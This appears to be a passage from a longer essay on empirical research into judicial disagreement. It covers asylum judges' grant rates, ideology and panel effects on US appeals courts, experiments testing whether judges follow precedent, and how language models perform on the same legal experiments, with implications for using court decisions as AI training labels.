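Fischman applied the method to the New York Immigration Court in 2003. People can get asylum in the United States if they have a well-founded fear of persecution in their home country for reasons such as religion or political opinion. To keep the caseloads comparable, Fischman used only the 2,593 claims by Chinese applicants who had applied for asylum themselves rather than raising it as a defence against deportation.

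Among the 27 judges who decided at least 50 of these claims, one granted 2% and another 89%. The others were spread fairly evenly in between, so a few eccentric judges can't account for the differences. Fischman counted withdrawn and abandoned claims as refusals, because applicants were more likely to give up when they had a strict judge. Leaving those claims out would have hidden part of the judges' influence.

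Two randomly chosen immigration judges would have disagreed about between 28.8% and 51.7% of the asylum claims. Even the lower figure exceeds the Supreme Court's average of about 24% in its 2025 term, although the Court picks its cases partly because they are difficult. The comparison is rough, since the justices discuss a case before they publish their votes and the immigration judges decided alone. The asylum data are also more than twenty years old. Still, they show that deciding many similar cases does not necessarily lead judges to agree.

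If each claim had one right answer, the judges got at least 20% of them wrong. If the law left a fifth of the claims open, at least 10% of the decisions were still wrong. The judges could all have avoided mistakes only if the law left more than four-fifths of the claims open.

The same arithmetic limits any model that predicts these decisions without data on who the judge is. Such a model gives one answer to each claim, so its answers can't all match the decisions of judges who differ this much. At least 20% of its predictions would be wrong, however much information it had about the applicants. A developer who saw accuracy stop at 80% might blame the model, when the cause was disagreement among the judges whose decisions served as labels.

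### Law, facts and sentences

The New York judges may have differed on the facts as well as the law, so the figures don't measure how unclear asylum law was. Some judges may have read "well-founded fear" more broadly than others. But an applicant's own account is often the main evidence, and some judges may have been readier to believe it, which would fit Jerome Frank's scepticism about how courts find facts. Fischman points out that "error" and "indeterminacy" here cover findings of fact as well as questions of law.

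A clearer statute or a ruling from a higher court would make later training labels much more consistent only if the judges had disagreed mostly about what the law meant, rather than about the facts. Researchers could separate the two kinds of disagreement by giving the same judges files that state what happened to each applicant. Any disagreement that disappeared would have been about the facts.

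Sentencing disagreements differ because judges who choose different terms within the legal range may both be right. How often they disagree also depends on how precisely the label records the sentence. For example, judges who never choose the same number of months might always agree on whether to send the offender to prison. Fischman's method needs a question with two possible answers, and the disagreement rate for the same judges depends on which question the researcher chooses.

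The clearest disagreements about law itself are circuit splits, in which two appeals courts interpret the same federal law differently. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026), the appeals courts often have the final word on the law in their regions because the Supreme Court decides so few cases. It decided 68 argued cases in each of its 2023 and 2024 terms. Until the Supreme Court settles a split, trial judges must follow the appeals court for their own region, so the same conduct may be clearly legal in Texas and clearly illegal in California. A dataset that included cases from both states would seem to contain contradictory labels unless it recorded where each case arose.

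Reversal rates also vary between fields of law. In the year to September 2025, appeals courts reversed 11.5% of decisions in lawsuits between private parties that did not involve prisoners, compared with 7.5% in criminal cases and 6.2% in appeals from government agencies. These rates also depend on who appeals and how closely the higher court reviews the decision, so they are not a sound basis for ranking the fields by how clear their law is. They can also be unstable. The rate for bankruptcy appeals fell from 24.4% in 2015 to 4.3% in 2025. That year, the Second Circuit, which includes New York, decided 417 of the country's 648 bankruptcy appeals and reversed only one. The other circuits together reversed nearly 12%.

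Lawmakers can also reduce disagreement by changing the question that officials have to answer. In 1978 the US Social Security Administration introduced a grid for deciding some claims for disability benefits. Officials look up factors such as age, education and work experience in a table instead of judging broadly whether a person could find work. The agency justified the grid partly by saying it would make decisions more consistent. Two officials who agree about the facts should reach the same result, though they may still disagree about facts such as how much the claimant can lift.

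## How much do ideology and fellow panel members change the result?

The New York immigration judges decided alone, and their figures show that they differed but not why. Political ideology is an obvious possible explanation, and researchers can test for it on the three-judge panels of the US federal courts of appeals. They can also test for panel effects, where a judge's vote depends on who the other two judges are.

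### A near-lottery

Each appeals court assigns judges to panels, and cases to panels, more or less at random. Researchers can therefore compare panels without measuring how strong each claim was, just as they can compare single judges who receive their cases at random.

Cohen (2024), in *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions*, reviews tests of whether panel assignments are random. Several studies found that they looked random. Two more recent studies, one by Marin Levy and one by Levy and Adam Chilton, found reasons they might not be, because courts work around holidays, conflicts of interest and the schedules of semi-retired judges. Cohen reports that even these two studies described the departures from randomness as small and unrelated to what researchers usually study.

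Researchers still have to compare panels from the same court and period. Civil rights plaintiffs who can choose where to sue would rather be in the Ninth Circuit, in the West, than in the Fifth, which includes Texas. Researchers who compared panels nationally could therefore mistake differences between lawsuits for differences between judges. Studies of published opinions have another weakness, because a panel decides whether to publish after it has received the case. The published cases may therefore differ from panel to panel, even though random assignment makes the cases alike when they arrive.

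Most studies use the party of the president who appointed a judge as a stand-in for the judge's ideology. This measure is crude because presidents sometimes appoint moderates or misjudge their nominees. Cohen points out that such errors tend to hide a real difference rather than create one.

### Environmental rules in Washington

The D.C. Circuit hears most challenges to federal environmental rules. *Environmental Regulation, Ideology, and the D.C. Circuit* (Revesz, 1997) examines how its judges voted when companies asked them to strike down such rules. Panels with a Republican majority ruled against the Environmental Protection Agency more than half the time, and panels with a Democratic majority did so less than 15% of the time, according to the summary in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals* (Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman, 2004). Revesz also found that the ideology of a judge's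 two colleagues predicted her vote better than her own ideology did.

*Judges, Ideology, and Policy in the Administrative State* (2001) examined environmental rules that this court sent back to the agency between 1985 and 1995, and its results contrasted sharply with the studies that had found partisan voting. However, its sample included only rules the court rejected, so it can't show which panels were more willing to uphold a rule.

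Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller studied the same court in 1998, in cases where the Supreme Court had told judges to accept any reasonable reading an agency gave to an unclear statute. (The Supreme Court abandoned this instruction in 2024.) Their most striking result, as reported by Sunstein and colleagues, concerns cases where a Republican majority could be expected to dislike what the agency had done. Panels of three Republican appointees upheld the agency 33% of the time. Panels of two Republican appointees and one Democratic appointee upheld it 62% of the time, even though the two Republican appointees could have outvoted the third judge.

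### Dampening and amplification

Sunstein and colleagues extended this research to 4,958 published decisions from all the regional appeals courts. They chose 13 fields in which they expected politics to matter, such as affirmative action, abortion and disability discrimination, and coded each judge's vote as liberal or conservative. For example, a vote to give a sex discrimination plaintiff any relief counted as liberal. On average, Democratic appointees cast liberal votes 51% of the time and Republican appointees 38%. *Are Judges Political?* (Sunstein, Schkade and colleagues, 2006) enlarged the sample to 6,408 decisions, according to a review in Commonweal. In later totals reported in the Star Tribune, the two rates were about 52% and 40%.

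In the ten fields where party affected judges' votes, fellow panel members affected them about as much. The table shows how often judges in the 2004 study cast liberal votes in those fields.

| Judge | With two Republican appointees | With one appointee of each party | With two Democratic appointees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican appointee | 30% | 35% | 44% |
| Democratic appointee | 45% | 51% | 63% |

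A Republican appointee sitting with two Democratic appointees votes almost exactly like a Democratic appointee sitting with two Republican appointees. Sunstein and colleagues call this dampening, because the other two judges weaken the judge's usual tendency. Amplification occurs when all three judges come from the same party and that tendency grows stronger. In affirmative action cases, which show both effects, Republican appointees who sat with two Democratic appointees voted to uphold the programme 65% of the time, compared with 61% for Democratic appointees who sat with two Republican appointees. But a university defending its programme had about a one-in-three chance of winning before three Republican appointees and a better than four-in-five chance before three Democratic appointees.

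The effects also appeared in a field few voters have heard of. When a company can't pay its debts, a creditor may ask the court to make the owners pay instead, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Democratic appointees voted to pierce the veil 41% of the time and Republican appointees 27%.

In abortion and death penalty cases, judges' votes differed by the party of the president who appointed them but hardly changed with the rest of the panel. Democratic appointees voted for the pro-choice side 70% of the time and Republican appointees 49%. Sunstein and colleagues suggest that judges hold their views on these subjects too firmly to be swayed by the other panel members.

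Neither the appointing president's party nor fellow panel members made a noticeable difference to how judges voted in criminal appeals, in claims that the government had taken private property without paying for it, or in challenges to Congress's power to regulate commerce. In the commerce cases, Democratic appointees voted to uphold the law 99% of the time and Republican appointees 95%. Clear precedent or a political consensus between the parties might explain such agreement, and Sunstein and colleagues say they can't separate the two with their data. The critical legal scholars raised the same difficulty about easy cases.

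Whole panels differed more than individual judges. The average rate of liberal decisions rose from 34% for three Republican appointees to 39%, 50% and 61% as Democratic appointees replaced them one at a time. Majority voting alone explains some of the larger difference between panels. If each judge independently votes liberal with probability *p*, the chance that at least two out of three do so is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. In fields where panels differed, Republican appointees voted liberal 34% of the time and Democratic appointees 50%. The formula turns that 16-point gap into a 23-point gap between all-Republican and all-Democratic panels. The actual gap in those fields was 35 points, which Sunstein and colleagues take as evidence that judges influence one another. The comparison is only rough, because judges who hear the same case don't vote independently even if they never speak, since a very strong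 claim attracts all three votes.

The 34% and 61% are also averages across fields, so 55 decisions on campaign finance count as much as 1,176 criminal appeals. Weighting the fields by their number of decisions reduces the gap from 27 points to about 23.

### Half a million ordinary appeals

Sunstein and colleagues expected party to matter much less outside such controversial fields. Cohen tested this with about 670,000 decisions from 1985 to 2020, including the unpublished ones that make up most of the courts' work. In about 550,000 of them, one side looked weaker, such as a prisoner suing a prison, an immigrant facing deportation or a customer suing a bank. Cohen counted a decision as favouring the weaker side if that side appealed and got the ruling at least partly reversed or sent back, or if the stronger side appealed and failed.

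In all six categories of such cases, the weaker side won more often when the panel had more Democratic appointees. After adjusting for differences between courts, years and types of case, Cohen estimates that the weaker side won 13% of the time before three Republican appointees and 20% before three Democratic ones. In the remaining civil cases, between two individuals or two institutions, panels with more Democratic appointees were more likely to overturn the trial court. Cohen (2025), the published version, uses about 640,000 decisions and finds both patterns in categories covering about 90% of the cases.

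Sunstein and colleagues saw no effect in criminal appeals, but Cohen found that defendants' chances rose from about 10% to 15%. The earlier sample of 1,176 criminal decisions from three courts was probably too small to show this. Cohen had 199,000 from twelve.

Cohen also answers an argument by two former chief judges of the D.C. Circuit, Harry Edwards and Patricia Wald. Fischman and Law, in *What Is Judicial Ideology, and How Should We Measure It?*, describe Edwards as a vocal critic of this kind of research. Edwards and Wald argued that since appeals panels nearly always agree, judges of both parties must be finding the same answer in the law. Cohen repeated the analysis using only unanimous decisions, about 97% of the total, and the pattern remained. Three Republican appointees may all reject a claim that three Democratic appointees would all accept. A 3–0 vote is therefore weaker evidence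 of settled law than it looks, and a dataset that gave it a soft label of 3/3 would overstate how sure the courts are.

The size of the effect has also changed over time. *Panel Composition and Voting on the U.S. Courts of Appeals over Time* (Kastellec, 2011) analysed a random sample of about 11,500 published decisions from 1961 to 2002. All-Republican and all-Democratic panels did not consistently differ until the second half of the 1980s. By 2000–2002, all-Republican panels reached liberal results 29% of the time and all-Democratic panels 52%. Kastellec notes that in the same period presidents paid more attention to judges' ideology and the parties in Congress moved further apart. A model trained on decisions from the 1970s would have learned little connection between party and outcome.

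Newer research also examines the trial judge's party. In a working paper by Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, all-Democratic panels were 6.9 percentage points more likely to reverse a Republican trial judge than a Democratic one, according to India Education Diary's *NYU Study Uncovers Rising Partisanship in Federal Circuit Courts of Appeals*. Republican panels were 3.6 points less likely to reverse trial judges of their own party.

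### How many results would another panel change?

Cohen describes the rise from 13% to 20% as a 53% increase, which means seven more people win in every hundred cases. The table converts the main estimates in the same way. Its first two columns of figures show how many decisions out of 100 favoured the liberal or the weaker side.

| Cases | Three Republican appointees | Three Democratic appointees | Results changed by swapping these panels | Results changed by a second random panel |
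|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry challenges to environmental rules (Sunstein and colleagues) | 27 | 72 | 45 | 14 |
| Average of 13 contested fields (Sunstein and colleagues) | 34 | 61 | 27 | 9 |
| Immigration appeals (Cohen) | 7 | 19 | 12 | 4 |
| Published decisions with a weaker side (Cohen) | 29 | 42 | 13 | 4 |
| Unpublished decisions with a weaker side (Cohen) | 10 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| All decisions with a weaker side (Cohen) | 13 | 20 | 7 | 2 |

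The column for swapped panels assumes that both kinds of panel receive comparable cases. Like the minimum for the strict and lenient asylum judges, it also assumes that one panel would grant every claim the other grants, plus more. If this second assumption is wrong, the swap would change more results, up to 33 out of 100 in the last row.

Most litigants don't face a choice between two extreme panels, so the last column averages the differences between all possible pairs of panels, weighted by how often each pair would occur if the court drew a second panel at random for every case. The weights come from Cohen's data, in which about 20% of cases went to three Republican appointees, 40% to two Republican appointees and one Democratic appointee, 30% to one Republican appointee and two Democratic appointees, and 10% to three Democratic appointees. Applying those shares to Sunstein and colleagues'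 cases is a further assumption, because those cases come from other years and fields.

These are minimum figures, and they count only differences connected with party. Judges appointed by the same president can also disagree. Fischman (2011), in *Estimating Preferences of Circuit Judges*, tried to include such differences by estimating each judge's leaning in asylum appeals. In the model, a judge who disagrees with the majority dissents only if the result matters more to her than the burden of dissenting. Although 95% of the decisions were unanimous, Fischman concluded that roughly half of the cases could have come out differently before another panel.

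If half of the asylum cases depended on the panel, a second panel drawn at random would change at most 25 results out of 100, not 50. Suppose a share *p* of the possible panels would grant a particular claim. Two panels drawn at random would disagree about it with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one half. Fewer results would change if most panels leaned the same way, but the figure could still be several times what party alone explains.

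### Why do colleagues matter?

Two judges can always outvote the third, but the third may still affect the result by persuading them. Three judges who lean the same way will mostly think of arguments for their own side, and each becomes more confident on hearing the others agree. Psychologists call this group polarization. In experiments, juries that wanted to punish a defendant typically settled on a larger award than their middle member had favoured before the discussion. A judge from the other party may supply arguments for the other side.

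Another possibility is dissent aversion, which may lead either the lone judge or the majority to give way without being persuaded. A third, suggested by Cross and Tiller, is that the lone judge acts as a whistleblower. If the other two judges want to depart from precedent, the lone judge can write a dissent that draws the attention of the full appeals court or the Supreme Court. The threat should work best when the higher court would probably side with the dissenter.

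In a 2009 article on deliberation and strategy in the appeals courts, Kim found that judges in the majority on mixed panels voted differently depending on where the rest of their court stood relative to the panel. This suggests strategic voting, because persuasion among the panel's three judges would not produce that pattern. The full court can rehear a panel's case, so the majority has reason to consider the other judges' views.

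Earlier studies measured how a judge responds to her colleagues' party, sex or race. In *Interpreting Circuit Court Voting Patterns*, Fischman (2015) thinks there is a simpler explanation, which is that she responds to their votes. Fischman reanalysed 11 earlier studies, along with three new datasets, and found that in almost every type of case, each colleague's vote made a judge about 40 percentage points more likely to vote the same way.

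Suppose a Democratic appointee replaces a Republican one on a panel and is 15 points more likely to vote for the plaintiff. Her vote raises each colleague's chance of voting for the plaintiff by 40% of 15, or six points. The two colleagues also influence each other, so the total change for each of them, *x*, is given by *x* = 0.4 × (15 + *x*), which makes it ten points. In Sunstein and colleagues' table, replacing one Republican colleague with a Democratic one raises a judge's rate of liberal votes by five to 12 points, so the simple model is reasonably close.

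Fischman argues that such a uniform effect fits a strong habit of seeking agreement and raises doubts about theories based on deliberation or strategy. Under those theories, we would expect persuasion to matter more in complicated cases, and whistleblowing to matter only where a higher court might step in. Still, we can't tell from the votes whether a judge who joined her colleagues had changed her mind, and Kim's result suggests that strategy plays some part.

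Studies of sex and race provide another test. Kastellec cites three that found male judges more likely to support discrimination claims when a woman sat on the panel, and one that found a similar effect of nonwhite judges in affirmative action cases. If Fischman is right, a woman changes her colleagues' votes only where women vote differently from men. Sunstein and colleagues' results in sexual harassment cases fit this, since women voted like men and had no effect on the men they sat with. The results in Hu's *Broadening Diversity on the Bench* fit less well, because a judge's sex and race had no significant effect on that judge's own vote, yet having at least one woman or Black judge on a panel made liberal decisions more likely.

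Burbank and Farhang, in *Politics Identity and Class Certification on the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, found that panels with a majority of women more often allowed many plaintiffs to sue as a group, but that having a single woman on the panel made no difference. Together with the other studies, this suggests that a lone judge's influence depends on the subject, although studies of small numbers of panels can also disagree by chance.

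A lone Republican appointee also seems to have more influence than a lone Democratic one. In Cohen's unadjusted figures, the weaker side's success rate rose from 15% to 16% when one Democratic appointee joined an otherwise Republican panel, and fell from 20% to 17% when one Republican appointee joined an otherwise Democratic panel. Kastellec found a similar asymmetry in recent decades. Fischman's single figure of 40 points doesn't obviously explain this asymmetry.

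Some scholars want courts to put appointees of both parties on every panel, hoping that a potential dissenter will keep the majority closer to the law. McCloud (2025) considers whether courts could improve their decisions by strengthening panel effects. Kastellec estimates that 70% to 80% of panels since the mid-1950s have already been mixed, so requiring mixed panels would change only a minority of them.

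### Attitudes on the Supreme Court

All nine Supreme Court justices normally hear every argued case, so researchers have no second panel for comparison. The best-known theory of how they vote is the attitudinal model, developed by the political scientists Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth. In this model, justices compare the facts of a case with their policy preferences and vote accordingly. Police searches, for example, range from a glance through a car window to breaking into a bedroom at night. Each justice will accept searches up to some level of intrusiveness, and that level is higher for conservatives than for liberals. Segal and Spaeth thought justices could vote this way because they have life tenure, no court can overrule them, and they mostly choose cases in which the law leaves room for argument.

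Appeals judges have less freedom than Supreme Court justices, and ideology seems to matter less in their courts. *The Behavior of Federal Judges*, a 2013 book by Epstein, Landes and Posner, tentatively reaches that conclusion. *The New Legal Realism* (Miles and Sunstein, 2008) cites an earlier analysis of decisions since 1953 that found a president's ideology was more closely related to the votes of his Supreme Court appointees than to those of his appeals judges. Sunstein and colleagues add that the attitudinal model leaves out the influence of fellow panel members, which in their data was about as large as the effect of party.

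To test the model, researchers need a measure of each justice's attitudes. Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn introduced the most widely used one in 2002. Their method places the justices on a line, using only their votes in divided cases. Justices who often vote together end up close to each other. The chance that a justice votes to reverse the lower court is

*P*(reverse) = Φ(*a* + *b* × *θ*)

Here *θ* is the justice's position in that term, *a* and *b* are numbers estimated for the case, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. If *b* is large and positive, justices on the right of the line are much more likely to reverse. If *b* is close to zero, position hardly matters. The method allows each justice's position to change slightly from one term to the next, so it can account for a justice who becomes more liberal with age.

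Martin–Quinn scores are computed from justices' votes, without any information about politics. People read the scores as running from liberal to conservative because the order of the justices matches their reputations. Using a justice's score to explain the same votes it was computed from would be circular. Segal and Albert Cover avoided this problem in 1989 by scoring justices from newspaper editorials written before their confirmation. Using the appointing president's party as the measure also avoids it.

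Circularity can also enter when researchers decide which result counts as liberal, because a finding is poor evidence for ideology if either result can count as ideological. Sunstein and colleagues expected Republican appointees to be more sympathetic to people who claimed that a state law had unconstitutionally interfered with their contracts. Democratic appointees supported these claims slightly more often, 30% of the time against 24%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sunstein and colleagues still listed the field among those that supported their hypotheses, reasoning that Democratic appointees found the claimants more sympathetic.

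Differences in attitudes can't explain unanimous decisions, which made up 40% of the argued cases in the 2025 term. Another 28% were decided 6–3, so at most that share divided the six Republican appointees from the three Democratic ones. The balance varies from year to year. In the term that began in 2021, 6–3 decisions outnumbered unanimous ones, according to Empirical SCOTUS's *The Circuit Barrage* (2024).

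Some of the divided decisions don't fit a single line either. Justices Thomas and Jackson, the pair who agreed least often that term, should be at opposite ends. If position on the line settled every vote, they would agree only when the whole Court did, but they were also on the same side in about seven of the 34 divided decisions. A 5–4 decision is less of a problem for the attitudinal model. The six Republican appointees must split, but the most moderate one may have joined the liberals.

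The voting figures give a rough estimate of how much a change of justices could matter. Replacing one member of the majority with somebody who voted the other way would have reversed only the seven 5–4 decisions, or 12%. Replacing two could also have reversed the 6–3 decisions, bringing the total to 40%. These estimates assume that the other justices would have voted as they did, which may be wrong. *Valence and interactions in judicial voting* analysed Supreme Court votes from 1946 to 2021 and found strong evidence that justices influence one another. Once the study allowed for this influence, its estimates of the justices' leanings differed from the standard ideological scores. A new justice might therefore also change some of her colleagues' votes.

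## Do judges follow the law when it is clear?

Studies of appeals panels can show that a judge's party predicts some results, but not how the same judges would have ruled if the law had been different. Researchers can test that, and with it the realists' claim about contested appeals, by writing several versions of one case and assigning them to judges at random. The most famous evidence that something other than law influences judges comes from a study that did not use random assignment.

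### The hungry judges

In *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges who sat on parole boards. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The boards granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session and almost none by the end. Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges fall back on the easier choice, which is to leave the prisoner's situation unchanged.

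This explanation works only if the prisoners who came late in a session had cases as good as those who came early. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard learned from people who worked with the boards that the order was not random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without lawyers usually went last in each group. Those prisoners won about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they controlled for whether a prisoner had a lawyer.

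The psychologist Andreas Glöckner added another explanation in 2016. Granting a request took about seven minutes on average, and refusing one took about five. A judge with a few minutes left before lunch may sensibly put off a case that looks long. Because longer cases are more often successful, the last cases before the break tend to be quick refusals, even if the judge applies the same standard all day. In Glöckner's simulations, this kind of planning produced a steep decline in favorable rulings even though the simulated judges never got tired. He concluded that the original study overestimated the effect of hunger, but he did not show that hunger has no effect, and the size of any effect can't be determined from the parole data.

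### A war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, avoided the problem by controlling what each judge read. They gave 32 US federal judges (31 in later papers) 55 minutes with a real appeal from an international war-crimes tribunal and invented briefs about one easily understood point of law. In half of the versions an earlier decision supported the lower court's judgment, and in the other half it went against it. Half of the versions also portrayed the defendant sympathetically, although his character was irrelevant to the legal question. Combining the two changes gives four versions (a 2 × 2 design), so researchers can measure each influence separately.

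The precedent had no detectable effect, but the share of judges who upheld the lower court differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants, or about seven judges if each defendant had 16. Law professors who answered a survey expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant.

The result for sympathy is striking, but the result for precedent is weaker than it sounds. Two groups of 16 would have to differ by about 35 percentage points before we could be reasonably sure the difference wasn't due to chance, so the experiment could easily have missed the effect of a precedent that swayed three judges out of 16. Spamann and Klöhn also deliberately chose a weak precedent, so we learn how judges act when the law slightly favors one side, but not much about how they act when it is clear.

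The judges also had to explain their decisions in writing. Spamann and Klöhn report that none of these explanations mentioned the defendant's character. The judges wrote about the precedent, other legal arguments and policy. Anyone who read only their explanations would conclude that the law had decided the case.

Other experiments suggest that sympathy influences judges when a legal question is open. Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015), in *Heart Versus Head*, asked judges whether a man who pasted a fake visa into his genuine passport had forged an identity document. His reason for coming to the United States had no bearing on the legal question, but judges were more inclined to say yes if he had come on a mission for a drug cartel than if he had come to earn money for his sick daughter's treatment.

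Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the war-crimes appeal to 91 students from elite US law schools. The students' decisions followed the precedent and not the defendant's character, the opposite of what the judges did.

### Which state's law?

A later experiment used clearer law. Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges an invented case about a car accident and 50 minutes to decide it. The researchers registered their plan of analysis in advance, so they couldn't choose a method afterwards to suit the results.

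When people from one state crash in another, the court first has to decide which state's law applies. Wyoming uses an old rule, *lex loci delicti*, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a modern standard, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. If two Nebraskans crash in Kansas, the rule selects Kansas law, while the standard points to Nebraska law because the question is how much one Nebraskan owes another. The choice mattered in the experiment because Kansas capped damages and Nebraska did not.

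The judges were told to act as a court in either Wyoming or South Dakota, the two forum states. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and either the plaintiff or the defendant was the more sympathetic party, which made eight versions. The table leaves out sympathy. Its last two columns show how two imaginary judges with fixed habits would do.

| Court | Accident | Both parties' home | Law that should apply | Judge who always uses the law of the accident | Judge who always avoids the cap |
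|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas | Right | Wrong |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska | Right | Right |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska | Wrong | Right |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas | Wrong | Wrong |

The real judges reached the legally correct result in about 32 of 61 cases (52%). Tossing a coin would have got about 50%. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions, or that the rule constrained judges more than the standard did. In their 2021 draft, they had described the evidence about rules as stronger. They found no sign that sympathy mattered.

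Judges can decide predictably and still score low for following the law. Both imaginary judges in the table are completely predictable, and both score exactly 50%. The real judges showed some of each imaginary judge's habit. Many awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. Spamann and Klerman (2023), in a short account of the experiment, report that judges who should have used South Dakota's standard tended to follow the old rule instead. A low score is therefore compatible with the realists' idea that decisions have regular causes, which may not be the stated ones.

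In *Bias in Choice of Law*, Klerman (2023) used a large database of vehicle accident cases and found some evidence that state courts favour residents of their own state, but no such evidence for federal courts.

Sympathy may have mattered so much in the war-crimes appeal, and not in the car accident, because a war criminal's character arouses stronger feelings than a motorist's. The clearer law in the car accident case may also have left less room for feelings, although that is hard to reconcile with how seldom the judges followed it. Or the first experiment, with only 32 judges, may have exaggerated the effect. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

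### Politics and the meaning of a statute

Judges' political views might distort their reading of the law even when they feel nothing for the people involved. Dan Kahan, David Hoffman and colleagues tested this in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), with 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. In one problem, participants had to decide whether people who had left reusable water containers in the desert had broken a law against littering. In one version the water was for migrants crossing the border illegally, and in another it was for workers building a fence to keep migrants out.

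Members of the public tended to read the law in whatever way suited their values, and the law students did so almost as much. The judges and lawyers did not, although the judges disagreed with one another, as the public did, about subjects such as climate change and legalising marijuana. Kahan and colleagues concluded that legal training and experience protect people from this bias, but only when they are doing legal reasoning. Llewellyn used the phrase "situation sense" for a judge's trained feel for a type of case.

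These results seem to conflict with the party differences among appeals judges because the questions were different. Politics has little bearing on whether a water container is litter once one ignores who left it there, but whether a university may consider race in admissions is a political question however one describes the parties. The experiment gives some reason to rely on judges to agree about ordinary statutory wording, but less reason to expect agreement where the law requires a moral or political judgment.

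In the two experiments, law students followed the law more closely than judges in the war-crimes appeal but were more biased than judges about the littering statute. This may be because the appeal came with a precedent to follow, while the statute left students to decide for themselves what "litter" meant. If so, we shouldn't expect people who follow legal authority faithfully to be as reliable when there is none.

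### Language models as judges

The same caution applies to language models. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the war-crimes appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Like the students, the model followed the precedent and ignored sympathy. Posner and Saran then tried to make it behave more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel would rule and telling it to take sympathy into account. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that another AI model drafted and Posner and Saran edited, GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

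In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran then tested a newer model, GPT-5, on the car accident case. It gave the legally correct result in 100% of cases, under both the rule and the standard, compared with the judges' 52%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, but some of the other models they tested did depart from the law. Posner and Saran think the trend is towards error-free formalism, and leave open whether that makes the models better or worse judges than people.

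The test was fairly easy for a model that had read a great deal of American law. Textbooks cover which state uses which approach, and Klerman and Spamann's experiment had been public for years, so the model may even have seen a discussion of the answers. These advantages would not explain why federal judges did so badly with the materials in front of them, but they do mean that the model's perfect score is weak evidence of how it would do on harder legal questions.

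*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) is the most extensive follow-up and covers more kinds of case. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People tended to balance the legal rule against the justice of the particular case, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less rigid, which is a little more success than Posner and Saran had. The models were still far more rigid than people, and their answers varied much less.

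Unlike a judge, a model may switch from always following the law to always favoring justice when one word in the prompt changes. If so, any labels it produces depend on who wrote the prompt.

In a 2026 lecture described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner suggested that models are formalist because they learn the "official story" of law, meaning the reasoning that judges publish. This fits the war-crimes experiment well, since the judges' opinions omitted the factor that best predicted their votes. Students also learn law mostly from published opinions. But this is only a hypothesis, because companies also train their models to follow instructions, and that alone might produce the same behaviour.

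### Did the judges make mistakes?

These results could mean that the judges got the law wrong and the model got it right. In that case, the model's answer is the better correctness label, and the judges' decisions are outcome labels with many errors. Or the judges may have been weighing something that the doctrine leaves out, which would make the "correct" answer too narrow. Posner and Saran lean towards the second reading. They suggest that an experienced judge knows when following precedent would be unjust, and that departing from the rules may be an essential part of judging. The AI-written draft of their summary included a proposal to use models where emotion might cloud a judge's view, and they added a note doubting that there are many such cases.

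Part of their argument is that most people would rather have an experienced judge than a law student, so a model that resembles the student looks like the worse judge. In the lecture, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" But judges may be better than students at assessing witnesses or running a trial and still be worse at a technical question they last studied thirty years ago. In a real case, they would have clerks to research it and lawyers to point out their mistakes.

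It is hard to argue that the judges in the war-crimes appeal were wise to let the defendant's character influence them. Character might properly affect a sentence, but it has no bearing on a point of law that would apply equally to an unlikeable defendant. The judges' silence about character also suggests that they didn't think it a good reason, since they could have written it down. This isn't conclusive, because Llewellyn's New York judges never mentioned the falling prices either, and they were arguably enforcing a sensible norm. But it is difficult to think of a comparable norm that would make the legal elements of a war crime depend on whether the accused is likeable.

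The car accident case is less clear-cut. A judge who refuses to cut an injured person's damages may be acting on a decent conviction that people who cause harm should pay for all of it. The judges were probably not just acting out of pity, since sympathy for the particular plaintiff made no difference. But a legislature had considered how much injured people should recover and chosen a cap. That gives those who want AI to learn from law because elected lawmakers wrote it a strong reason to prefer the model's answer. And no theory of justice explains why judges in South Dakota would fall back on Wyoming's rule. That looks like habit or a mistake. According to the account of Posner's lecture, the judges made occasional factual and legal errors.

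The judges' departures from the law probably had several causes, and a single error rate combines them. Showing the judges the doctrine's answer would help to separate these causes. A judge who responds "I missed that" made a mistake, while one who defends the decision was weighing something other than the doctrine.

### Who decided what was correct?

The 100% and 52% figures also depend on an answer key. Klerman and Spamann, both law professors, created the key by working out what each state's doctrine required. Posner and Saran adopted it and counted any departure as an error.

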